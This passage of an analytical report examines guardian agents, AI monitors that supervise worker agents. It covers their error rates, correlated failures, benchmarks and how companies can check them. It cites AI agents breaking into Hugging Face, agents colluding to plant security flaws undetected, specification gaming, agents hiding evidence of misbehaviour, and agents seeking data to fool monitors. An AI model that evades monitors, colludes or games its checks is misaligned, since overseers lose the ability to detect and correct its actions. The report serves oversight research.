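The firm itself is the source for the claim that the test took place and worked. Its public summary doesn't name a lender or give a detection rate, false alarm rate or number of loans. The outputs it lists for supervision are payoff data, email summaries and generated responses, which are information rather than actions. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a guardian can stop a bad transfer.

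Deloitte acknowledges that too few people can build guardians, that connecting them to existing systems takes work, that the guardians themselves need supervision, and that vendors hype the technology. A company can build a guardian into its agents during development or add it afterwards as a separate system. Adding it afterwards avoids rebuilding the agents, but the guardian then has to rely on what the existing recorders capture.

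### Developers that monitor their own agents

Some AI developers supply both the worker agent and its monitor. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, an automated check replaces the permission prompts and evaluates commands without the user's help. By the definition adopted earlier, this check is a guardian in everyday use.

In a July 2026 post on its long-horizon models, which work on a task for long stretches, OpenAI described monitoring sequences of actions. Such monitoring could connect the payment agent's edit to the register with the transfer that follows. Whatever monitoring covered OpenAI's own agents that month did not stop them from breaking into Hugging Face.

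Microsoft presents itself as the first customer for its own controls. Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that the company already operates "in a world of hundreds of thousands of agents". This suggests the controls have been used at large scale, but his statement doesn't include how many harmful actions they stopped or how many acceptable ones they blocked.

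Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that companies should not rely on a model's maker to monitor it, which is also a reason to buy Microsoft's tools. The chipmaker Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform isolates agents in protected environments and can use hardware to track and stop them. UA.News reports that more than 100 technology companies back the platform and that Microsoft was among the first to take part.

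### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner estimates that businesses spend less than 1% of their AI agent budgets on guardian agents, IT Brew reports. It forecasts that this share will reach 5% to 7% by 2028.

Gartner's older forecast, from June 2025, was that guardian agents would make up "at least 10 to 15%" of agentic AI markets by 2030. It measures share of a market, while the newer forecast is based on customers' budgets, so the two don't form a single trend. Deloitte's guide repeats the older figure as "up to 15%", which turns Gartner's minimum into a maximum, and presents the prediction as certain.

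Both forecasts also depend on what counts as a guardian agent. Gartner uses the term loosely, which makes a 10% share of the market much easier to reach. Gartner also sells research and advice on this market, so it has a commercial interest. Its analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew that any company embracing AI agents needs guardian agents. The forecasts could still be right, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much to spend.

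Gartner predicts that by 2029 guardian agents will let more than 70% of companies do without about half of the existing security systems that protect their agents' activities. Microsoft's design, by contrast, enforces its restrictions through identity and access tools the company already sells, so customers would have to keep those tools. Litan says established security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto are buying smaller firms that are moving into guardian agents. If that continues, many customers may get guardian agents from their current security supplier, and it would be hard to distinguish the old systems from the new ones.

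The early customers will probably be companies that use agents in the back office. In Gartner's poll of May 2025, 52% of 125 respondents said their agents did or would work mainly on internal administration such as IT, human resources and accounting, which would include paying suppliers, while 23% named work with outside customers.

### Products that replay decisions

No commercial product seems to replay an agent's decisions for an auditor as a digital audit twin would. Microsoft Perception does part of this. Its Attack Investigation Agent follows evidence across devices, accounts, email and cloud systems, reconstructs the timeline of an attack, and identifies what the attacker compromised. Microsoft, as quoted by The Indian Express, also promises "traceability for practitioners to examine what happened" and to understand why the risk arose.

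If the 4,800 euros had gone to a thief, a timeline might show the email arriving, the agent changing the register, and the money leaving a few minutes later. Only a replay could show whether the agent would have paid the old account without the new bank details. According to Riley, Gallot wrote that future controls should explain why an agent acts, so Microsoft treats such explanations as future work.

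Audit twins remain research designs. Pang and colleagues did not test theirs on an agent in use at a company. Simpler related software exists, such as the open-source project *auditable*, which keeps decision records. Programmers can also rerun an agent from a saved point while debugging, but an auditor also needs the policy and the grants of authority that applied when the agent originally ran.

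Products like Agent 365 could make twins easier to build because they record what an agent was asked, what it did and what it called, which is much of what a replay requires. The company would have to add the rest, including the version of the payment policy in force at the time and the old register entry.

The table compares the main systems. Its last column names whoever has supplied the evidence so far.

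| System | What it observes | Power to intervene | Who runs it | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Guardian Agents | Signals from identity, data, devices, networks, cloud services and the agent's activity | Can restrict, isolate or stop an agent; some actions wait for a person | The customer's security staff, using Microsoft's software | Microsoft uses the controls itself; United Nations University called for real-world tests of the wider system |
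| Guardians in loan operations | Payoff data, email summaries and drafted replies | Correction or escalation, depending on severity | Deloitte, in its own test | Deloitte, with no error rates in its public summary |
| Automated check in Claude Code | Actions the coding agent proposes | Decides whether an action may run without a user's approval | Anthropic supplies it; customers use it | Anthropic, which also measured the human approvals it replaced |
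| DNative-Twin, a digital audit twin | A recorded decision with its evidence, policies and authority | None over the live agent; it can hold back a new version that fails its tests | Researchers | Its designers, on prepared material |

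## How reliable the monitors are

The figures Microsoft and Deloitte have published don't show how many harmful actions their guardians catch or how many acceptable ones they stop. Researchers have measured both for other monitors. Their results are easy to misread, because a monitor can do well in a test and still produce almost nothing but false alerts once deployed.

### What the error rates mean

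A monitor can miss a harmful action or flag an acceptable one. Three measures describe how often it gets things right or wrong:

- The detection rate is the share of unacceptable actions that the monitor flags. Many papers call it recall.
- The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are right.

Suppose a guardian checks 1,000 payments, 20 of them fraudulent, and flags 30. If 15 of those 30 are fraudulent, its detection rate is 75% (15 of 20), its false alarm rate is about 1.5% (15 of 980) and its precision is 50% (15 of 30).

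Any one of these figures can make a poor monitor look good. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, warns that a filter can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe material. *HazardAuditor* (2026) compared such filters on recorded agent runs. On one benchmark, every alert from Qwen3-Guard was correct, but it caught only 10.8% of the unsafe runs. ShieldGemma-27B also had perfect precision on R-Judge but caught only 1% of the unsafe runs there.

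A monitor that catches most unsafe actions can also flag many safe ones. *CAPSafe* (2026) tested whether language models could recognise dangerous actions by embodied agents, which act in physical surroundings. Google's Gemini caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also flagged 22.7% of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B caught 91.8% of the unsafe actions and flagged 6.6% of the safe ones.

Overall accuracy is even less useful when harm is rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alert is right 99.99% of the time.

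### Rare harm and false alerts

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of acceptable ones. The monitor catches 95 harmful actions and misses 5, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable actions. Only 95 of its 10,094 alerts are correct, a precision of 0.94%. A reviewer would have to read about 106 alerts for each harmful action found.

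The general formula is:

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. In the example, b is 0.0001. If half the actions in a test set were harmful, b would be 0.5 and the same monitor would have a precision of 99%.

If the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions, precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise precision to about 49%, because there would be only about 100 false alerts alongside the 95 true ones. At five minutes per alert, the company's staff would spend about 16 hours on the alerts instead of 841.

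False alerts can also lead people to stop fewer harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing dozens of harmless prompts. A queue in which 99 out of 100 alerts are false would probably have a similar effect. If the monitor flagged 95 harmful actions, reviewers might dismiss many of them.

A company can also raise precision by pointing the monitor at riskier actions. Suppose one in 100 requests to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent. A monitor with the original 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of about 49% on these requests, which matches what a hundredfold cut in false alarms achieved across all actions. This is a strong argument for the risk-based monitoring that Srikumar and Nguyen recommend.

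The two models in *CAPSafe* show that detecting slightly more harmful actions can mean many more false alerts. If their rates held for the million actions in the example, Gemini would catch 99 harmful actions and raise about 227,000 false alerts, while Qwen3-32B would catch 92 and raise about 66,000.

Many monitors return a score, and the company chooses the threshold for an alert. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested methods that use sample data to set an alarm rule with a limit on the false alarm rate. The tests used mathematics problems, where an alarm was correct if the model's solution was wrong. The methods mostly stayed within the limit, and those that set a single threshold did about as well as more complex ones.

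However, the limits in that test included 5% and 10%, and establishing a false-alarm rate of 0.01% takes far more data. A company would need roughly 30,000 acceptable actions in a row without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.01%, because a monitor with a true rate of 0.01% would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result. Tests of agent monitors usually use a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

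### A guardian with memory and a monitor without

*ORBIT* tested whether a guardian does better if it remembers what an agent has already done. The test was part of a wider framework for studying groups of AI agents, which lets researchers vary the attack, the defence, the connections between agents and how much each agent sees of the others' work. Arrangements include a star, in which an orchestrator hands out tasks to specialist agents, and a mesh, in which the agents deal with each other directly. The tasks include web browsing, coding, desktop work, customer service and the allocation of scarce resources such as hospital appointments. The researchers ran about 90 combinations of these conditions.

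Two of the defences differ mainly in the information they receive. The guardian judges each message or tool call against the agent's full history, while a simpler monitor receives only the message or call. Both use GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, and block anything with a suspicion score of 0.5 or more out of 1.

The most useful comparison comes from a coding task in which agents running on GPT-5.4 fixed several faults in the same software project. In some runs, one agent was "compromised", meaning it had secret instructions to add a security flaw. In others, two agents colluded to add one. The table gives the results for 50 runs of each kind. The "issues fixed" column comes from runs without an attack.

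| Defence | Attack success, one compromised agent | Attack success, two colluding agents | Issues fixed | False blocks in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% | 0 |
| Monitor that sees one message | 12% | 30% | 52.0% | 27 |
| Guardian with each agent's history | 12% | 34% | 57.5% | 31 |

The history made no measurable difference. Both defences cut the success rate of a single compromised agent by 60 percentage points, but neither measurably reduced collusion.

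The researchers say the guardian failed against collusion because each agent's actions could look harmless on their own. The guardian's memory couldn't fix this because it kept each agent's history separate. A guardian for the whole group would need a joint record of the agents' actions, much as METR's investigators needed the message board as well as the individual transcripts.

History can still be useful. In the payment example, the guardian needed the old account number and the agent's edit to the register to make sense of the transfer. In the coding task, the monitor could often recognise the attack from a single suspicious edit, so the history was less useful.

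These figures measure how often attacks succeeded, not how often they were detected. Without any defence, 28% of attacks by a compromised agent failed, so an attack success rate of 12% doesn't mean that the guardian detected 88%. The samples were also small. For collusion, the data are consistent with the monitor having reduced or increased attack success by as much as 14 percentage points.

False blocks were common but did little damage in this task. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 harmless runs. The agents usually found another way to do the work, and the small differences in the share of issues they fixed could easily be due to chance. A payment agent might not recover so easily, since there may be only one acceptable way to pay an invoice.

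The researchers also raised the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Over 50 harmless runs, false blocks fell from 27 to 3 for the monitor and from 31 to 4 for the guardian. But attacks by a compromised agent then succeeded 30% of the time against the monitor, more than twice the rate at the lower threshold, and 32% of the time against the guardian.

The monitor and guardian may interfere more with useful work in other tasks. In a browsing test with agents running on Qwen3-235B, the monitor reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 36% to 10%, and the guardian reduced it to 9%. The agents completed 94.2% of harmless tasks without a defence, 84.6% with the monitor and 82.7% with the guardian. The test included only 52 harmless tasks, so chance could explain part of the drop.

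All the attacks in *ORBIT* used fixed templates. A real attacker could adapt after a failure, so the researchers acknowledge that their method probably overstates how well the defences work. Its evidence of weakness is more convincing, because two defences that did well against one kind of attack failed against another even though the attackers didn't adapt.

### Language models as judges of traces

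In *ORBIT*, a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it agreed with a human grader on 91 of 100 samples. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents do harm while carrying out harmless requests. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 300 runs by agents based on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and three people reviewed each verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the majority of reviewers 90.0% of the time, while pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time on average.

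This is close to human performance, but the conditions helped the model. It received a list of unsafe actions for each task, the full trace and the final state of the system. An inline guardian has to decide before the outcome is known. The reviewers also saw the model's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. The agreement rate doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms, so it can't be used in the precision formula.

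Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, measured the two errors separately for 22 language models. They built 1,505 pairs of examples, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable response to the same request. The examples fall into three groups:

- safety and permission violations, such as insecure code
- sycophancy and bias, where a misleading cue steers the model to a wrong answer
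- specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task properly

The models missed from less than 10% to about 70% of unacceptable responses, depending on the model. Models that missed fewer tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). For example, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed relatively few but had moderately high false alarm rates.

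The monitor's instructions also affected this balance. When Yang and colleagues asked the models to quote evidence for each accusation, the models caught more safety violations but raised many more false alarms. The request may have led them to read too much into suspicious-looking passages. It hardly helped them detect sycophancy, perhaps because there was often no single passage to quote.

Training a monitor on known violations brought large but narrow gains. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code, and its miss rate on similar examples fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code tasks rose from 49% to 86%. After training on the full collection of 153,581 examples, the model still missed 70% of the specification gaming.

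A company that trains a guardian on its own past incidents could run into this problem. For example, a guardian trained on fraudulent changes of bank details might become excellent at spotting them but worse at noticing duplicate invoices. Most examples in the benchmark are answers, code or written reasoning rather than long series of tool calls, so the exact rates may not apply to a payment agent.

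#### Judging before the harmful step

An inline guardian has a harder task than a judge that can read the whole trace. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this harder task with 1,000 written action sequences, half of which lead to an unethical act. The monitor is given only the steps before that act and has to predict whether it will follow. The cases come from academic life, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life.

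The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Human annotators averaged 0.907 after the researchers removed those who scored below 0.3. Gemma3-27B, a general language model, scored 0.839. The three Qwen3Guard safety filters scored between 0.175 and 0.261.

In a set where half the cases are unethical, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.667. The smallest general model in the test scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, so it probably flagged every case. The specialised filters had much lower F1 scores than a monitor that flags everything.

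The filters' low scores fit the results in *HazardAuditor*. Developers built these filters mainly to recognise harmful requests and responses, and an agent's actions can be harmful even if no single step contains harmful text. Specialised training on agent runs can help. HazardAuditor's model averaged 89.8% accuracy on three sets of such runs, although this result comes from its developers.

Letting a model reason at length before it answered didn't help in *PreAct-Bench*, and it lowered the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 0.208. A company should therefore test whether a slower, more expensive reasoning mode improves its guardian or makes it worse.

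### When two monitors miss the same action

A second monitor can catch what the first one misses, provided that they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If their errors are correlated, the share is higher:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here p is the miss rate of each monitor and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors miss exactly the same actions. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the chance that both monitors miss an action is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second monitor then catches 45% of the actions that the first one misses, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

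The same formula applies to false alarms if the company acts only when both monitors raise an alert:

| Correlation | Both miss a harmful action (10% each) | Both flag an acceptable action (1% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Two independent monitors could therefore solve much of the problem with rare events. If each had the 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate of the earlier example, requiring both to agree would reduce the false alarm rate to 0.01%. They would catch about 90 of the 100 harmful actions, with a precision of about 47%. If the monitors had a correlation of 0.5, they would catch about 93, but they would also raise more than 5,000 false alerts, and precision would be under 2%.

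Error rates also depend on whether a company requires one alert or two. If either monitor can stop an action, the pair misses less but raises more false alarms than one monitor would. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. A payment company might let either monitor hold a large transfer but require both to agree before shutting down an agent.

#### How much models' errors overlap

Most measurements of shared errors come from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on one collection of tests and 60% on another, both at least about twice the baseline rate. When two related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Models tended to agree more on their errors if they shared a developer or architecture, were similar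 in size, or were more accurate.

A majority vote among models can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote selects the most common answer, which is not always the correct one.

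Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. All four models in the comparison got the same six of the 46 questions wrong. The sample was too small to establish how much of the overlap was due to chance.

These percentages measure how often models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They are not the r in the formula, which also depends on how often both models are wrong at the same time. Two monitors that only answer "harmful" or "acceptable" always give the same wrong answer when both miss a harmful action. The value of 0.5 in the example is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for real guardians.

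*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) studied a case closer to guardian agents, comparing 24 monitors that looked for backdoors, or hidden weaknesses, in code. The average correlation between pairs rose from 0.04 among the weakest quarter of monitors to 0.29 among the strongest. Strong monitors agreed partly because they found the same real backdoors, while weak ones disagreed because they made different mistakes. A company that chooses two monitors because they disagree could therefore end up with two weak ones.

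That study also casts doubt on the importance of a model's family. An earlier draft reported apparently significant family effects, but they disappeared when the researchers accounted for the same monitor appearing in many pairs. This doesn't directly contradict the 2025 result, which concerned wrong answers to general questions rather than agreement between monitors. Buying the guardian and the worker agent from different developers is therefore a sensible precaution, but its benefit is uncertain. A company can learn more by running two monitors on the same known violations and counting how many both miss.

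### Guardians that are misled or outmatched

Two different models can still fail together if they read the same false information. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how content from outside a system can mislead the models that process it. Such content can mislead a guardian too. In the payment example, the guardian reads the same email as the worker agent, so a second opinion based on that email adds little.

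Giving monitors separate evidence can help more than adding models. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that monitors that approve payments tended to approve the same frauds when they relied on the same source. A rule that required approval based on at least two sources was as safe as the best vote-counting rule, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. For the supplier's new account, one check could use the email and invoice while another used the company's own register. Separate sources didn't protect against every attack in the tests, which is a reason to keep a fixed rule alongside the models.

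A guardian may also fail because it doesn't understand what the worker agent is doing. If the worker writes complicated software and the guardian is a weaker model, the guardian may not recognise a dangerous change even if it has the whole trace. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, note that less capable models give poor critiques when they review an agent's work.

A guardian is likely to be weaker than the agent it monitors, because it has to be cheap and fast enough to check every action, while a company may want the strongest available model to do the work. Yang and colleagues mostly limited their benchmark to models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens because monitoring with more expensive ones would be hard to afford. Of the models they tested, the cheaper open ones generally missed more than the commercial ones.

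A guardian can be useful even when it is weaker than the agent it monitors. In *ORBIT*, GPT-5 Nano supervised the much stronger GPT-5.4 and cut the success rate of compromised agents from 72% to 12%. A guardian also needs less ability when its task is narrow. For example, it can notice that an account number differs from the one in the register without matching the payment agent's general skill. The difference in ability matters most for open-ended work, where the guardian has to understand a plan before it can tell whether the plan is harmful.

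### Why test results may not carry over

Most of these tests use violations staged by researchers, which may be easier to recognise than real ones. Yang and colleagues kept examples of specification gaming only if two experts agreed that the model had exploited a loophole. This makes the labels reliable but removes the ambiguous cases that a guardian would meet in a company. Pang and colleagues' audit twin likewise achieved perfect recall on faults that they had injected themselves.

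Staging can also make a test too hard. The cases in *PreAct-Bench* were generated by a language model instructed to make each early step look innocent. Accidental mistakes aren't deliberately disguised, so a monitor might catch more of them than its score on the test suggests.

Human labels limit what a test can measure. The reviewers in *BARC-Bench* disagreed in about 7% of comparisons, and labels that inconsistent can't be used to establish a false alarm rate of 0.01%. A company could get much more consistent labels by defining violations more narrowly, for example as transfers to unconfirmed accounts, but the measured rate would then apply only to that rule.

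Test sets also contain far more harm than ordinary work does. AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each unacceptable example with an acceptable one, so half of its examples are unacceptable. Detection and false alarm rates may carry over to production if the individual cases are similar, but precision won't, because it depends on how common harm is. Readers have to recalculate a benchmark's precision using the base rate of harm for their own agents.

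Most companies don't know that base rate. They know which actions the monitor flagged and which later caused a visible problem, but a harmful action that nobody noticed counts as acceptable in their records. In the example with 1,000,000 actions, the monitor misses 5 harmful actions among the about 990,000 it doesn't flag. An auditor who picked unflagged actions at random would have to read about 198,000 to expect to find one.

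The auditor could instead sample the riskiest unflagged actions or plant artificial violations and count how many the monitor catches. Sampling risky actions makes misses easier to find, but the auditor has to guess correctly which actions are risky. Planted violations give a clear detection rate, but only for the kinds of violation the auditor thought to plant.

A monitor's error rates depend on the agent it watches. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that withholds an agent's answer if the record of its tool use looks wrong. On one set of runs, 85% of the answers that the main group of rules withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. On agents that used three other models, 30% to 45% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 43% to 55% of all answers. The researchers concluded that, for those agents, the monitor was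 no better than withholding answers at random.

The rules had stayed the same, but the new agents made different mistakes and left different traces. The monitor in that test looked for wrong answers rather than harmful actions, but a guardian could lose accuracy in the same way when a provider updates the model behind a worker agent. The company would then have to measure the guardian's error rates again, even if the guardian itself had not changed.

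## Who checks the guardian agent

A company uses a guardian agent to monitor its payment agent because the payment agent makes mistakes. The guardian makes mistakes too, and it can stop every payment the company owes. It therefore needs monitoring for the same reason, and so does whatever monitors it. Adding more language models doesn't end this regress, because each new model can also make mistakes, and models with overlapping blind spots may all miss the same fraud.

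Some checkers are easier to trust than the systems they check, so the assumption behind the regress doesn't always hold. A company can use a checker simple enough for people to read in full, or give the guardian so few powers that its mistakes do limited damage. It can also have people review a sample of the guardian's decisions and invite outsiders to attack the guardian. Each of these measures misses some kinds of error, so a company needs more than one.

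### Simple rules and limited powers

The rule that held the 4,800-euro transfer compares two account numbers and looks for a confirmation. An employee can read it and work out what it will do in every case, so nobody needs another model to check it. The company can also use such a rule to check the guardian's verdicts. Every night, a short program could list any transfers to changed accounts that the guardian released without a confirmation. Each one is a mistake by the guardian, however convincing its written reasons. But like the guardian's fixed rules, this program would miss a full payment for a half-empty delivery.

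A well-understood safeguard can also stop running without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

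*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's own report, traces the failure to a setting meant for internal testing. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of warnings, so reviewers had no warnings to see. Anthropic later used a model to search the stored conversations, and people read 62 that were labeled high-risk. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

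If the guardian can hold a payment but can't send money, edit the register or change permissions, an attacker who takes control of it gains much less. The attacker could still make it release a bad payment or hold every good one. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes an extreme version of these limits, a model that takes no actions of its own and only estimates how likely a proposed action is to break a safety rule. Limited powers don't improve a guardian's judgement, though, and a wrong estimate can let a bad payment through even if the guardian has no tools.

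A guardian with few powers doesn't have to be the strongest model available. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites work by Kale and colleagues, who compared monitors that read a whole transcript at once, read it in sequence or worked in a hierarchy. The monitor's structure mattered more than how much information the researchers gave it, and a good structure allowed a weaker model to monitor a stronger agent.

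### Metagovernance

Gartner calls the controls on guardian agents "metagovernance". Its February 2026 market guide, as IT Brew reports, recommends live monitoring of guardians and "immutable, timestamped logs" of what they do. Gartner's analysts warn that without independent safeguards, supervising agents could introduce errors and security weaknesses of their own. *Guardian Agent Metagovernance (Guards for the Guardians)*, an entry in a third-party wiki, lists five controls from the guide and adds practical detail. For the payment guardian, they would look like this:

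- **Separate identity:** The guardian has its own login, separate from the payment agent's, with only the permissions it needs.
- **Filtering:** Software screens what the guardian reads and writes, including for instructions aimed at the guardian itself.
- **Restricted actions:** The guardian can call only approved functions, and only so many times an hour. Staff can undo what it does. They try out new rules in a dry run, which records what the guardian would have done without doing it.
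- **Live monitoring:** Staff track how often the guardian intervenes or escalates. A sudden rise may mean that someone is attacking the agents or that the guardian is malfunctioning.
- **Logs:** A permanent entry for each verdict, including "allow", shows the proposed action, the evidence the guardian had, and the rule or judgement behind the verdict.

A sudden drop in interventions deserves as much attention as a rise, since a guardian that has stopped running raises no alerts. Companies also have to protect the logs from the agents. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat monitoring tools as critical to security because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

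These controls restrict a guardian and preserve evidence, but they don't show whether its verdicts were right. A guardian that stops 30 frauds a day and one that stops 30 honest invoices a day would both record 30 blocks. The wiki entry includes a human review of a sample of blocked actions, which would distinguish the two but wouldn't reveal frauds that the guardian let through.

If the company uses another guardian for the live monitoring, that guardian also needs a checker, and so on. The wiki entry proposes ending this chain with a small guardian that has a very narrow task and whose work people audit on a fixed schedule. This is sensible, but the whole chain of checks then depends on how well those people do the audit.

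### People as the last check

Someone who reads a few hundred of the guardian's decisions a month doesn't have to keep pace with the agents. Reading the raw record can also reveal problems that no automatic measure covers. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents searched for training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave.

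One agent wrote that the task amounted to getting around safety monitoring. It stopped looking for new techniques and said so in the agents' shared notebook, and other agents then did the same. The automatic scores stayed normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slow and found the explanation in the notebook.

People are less useful as a check on an AI system if they adopt its verdict. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) examined how people work with AI agents that help them audit another AI system, in this case a shopping assistant. One agent proposed ways to make the assistant fail, another looked for failures in the conversation, a third drafted a report, and a fourth combined the finished reports for specialists.

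The researchers recruited 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of testing. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures without AI help and 12 minutes with the first three agents, in varying order. The average success rate per student rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. The students decided for themselves what counted as a success, so the agents may have changed how the students judged success as well as how they attacked.

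The detecting agent reported a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges. The students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those 275, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. But they counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attacks, which suggests that the detector flagged far too much, as some students complained. One student said that when working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

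The study had no independent verdicts, so some of this agreement may have been justified. Still, a company that shows reviewers the guardian's verdict first can't tell whether they agree or are just repeating it. Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the guardian's.

#### Why practitioners wanted the auditing agents tested

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce. In sessions of about an hour, each tried one or two attacks, examined the students' records and used a dashboard that summarised them. They soon turned from the shopping assistant to the agents that had audited it. One described the change in her or his work this way: "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

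They wanted to know when someone had last updated the attack strategies and whether these reflected current techniques. One worried that generated attacks "converge upon averages" and so explore a narrower range of behaviour. Some warned that a model's own blind spots may affect its audit of another model. The study was open to that objection because its auditing agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

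The practitioners also wanted to repeat a successful attack after a repair. If the detector finds 20 failures before the repair and 5 afterwards, the assistant may have improved, but the count could also have fallen because someone changed the detector or let the attacks go out of date. Four interviews can't establish how common these concerns are among practitioners, but the problem arises in any repeated audit where the measuring instrument can change.

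### A practical test programme

A company should record which version of the guardian's model, instructions, rules and alert threshold produced each verdict. It can then run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases to see what a change did. It needs to do this after every change to the guardian or the worker agent, because a guardian's error rates depend on the agent it watches.

The recorded cases should include violations planted by the company, so that it knows the right answer. For the payment guardian, the company could invent a supplier, send an invoice in the supplier's name, and follow up with an email announcing a new bank account. The company would own that account, so it would keep the money if the guardian missed the fraud. It should also plant similar but harmless cases, such as a properly confirmed change of account, to measure false alarms.

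If the guardian catches all 59 planted violations of one kind, the company can be 95% confident that the guardian misses less than 5% of violations of that kind. This result doesn't apply to other kinds, such as duplicate invoices. The company should hide some planted cases from the guardian's developers, who might otherwise tune it to the test.

At least a few planted test cases should go through the live system every day, along the same route as real invoices. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regular tests of this kind. A test sent through the contractors' platforms could have exposed the missing filters within days instead of eleven months.

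#### Testing the guardian as it will be used

Planted cases can still make the guardian look more reliable than it is if they reach it in a different form from real ones. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that judged the quality or safety of actions. The models tended to rate an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier output than when the same action appeared in a new conversation.

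A coding test measured how often a model rated a working repair higher than a faulty one. The score was 0.99 out of 1 when the model rated repairs in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its own repair in its next response, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in the same response. In another setting, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code written after it had read a planted malicious instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written the action did not cause the bias, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably remove it.

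The bias was much weaker, and sometimes absent, when another model or a person had written the action. A company that tests a self-checking agent on a stored library of violations could therefore overestimate how well the agent checks itself. The company should have the guardian judge actions in a separate conversation and test it on actions the worker agent has just produced.

#### Sampling what the guardian let through

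To look for kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant, reviewers can read a random sample of actions that the guardian didn't flag. Suppose they read 300 and find no violation. The highest violation rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result comes from:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

If reviewers find no violations in a random sample of 300 unflagged actions, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate among all unflagged actions is about 1% (p ≈ 0.0099). At a rate of 1%, a sample of that size would contain no violations only about 5% of the time. For any sample with no violations, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. If the reviewers find one violation in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

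In the earlier example of a million actions, the guardian left about 990,000 unflagged. If even 1% of those were harmful, it would have missed 9,900 harmful actions. It actually missed only 5, but a clean sample of 300 unflagged actions would not distinguish it from a guardian that missed thousands. A sample of that size would probably expose a guardian that had broken down so badly that one in 20 of its unflagged actions was harmful.

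Sampling a riskier group gives a more useful bound. Suppose the company has 2,000 unflagged changes to bank details. If a random sample of 300 contained no violations, the upper bound for the group would be about 20 violations. The company should also sample some ordinary actions.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to about 2%. Mixing a few planted violations into the sample would show how many the reviewers catch.

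### Testing by outsiders

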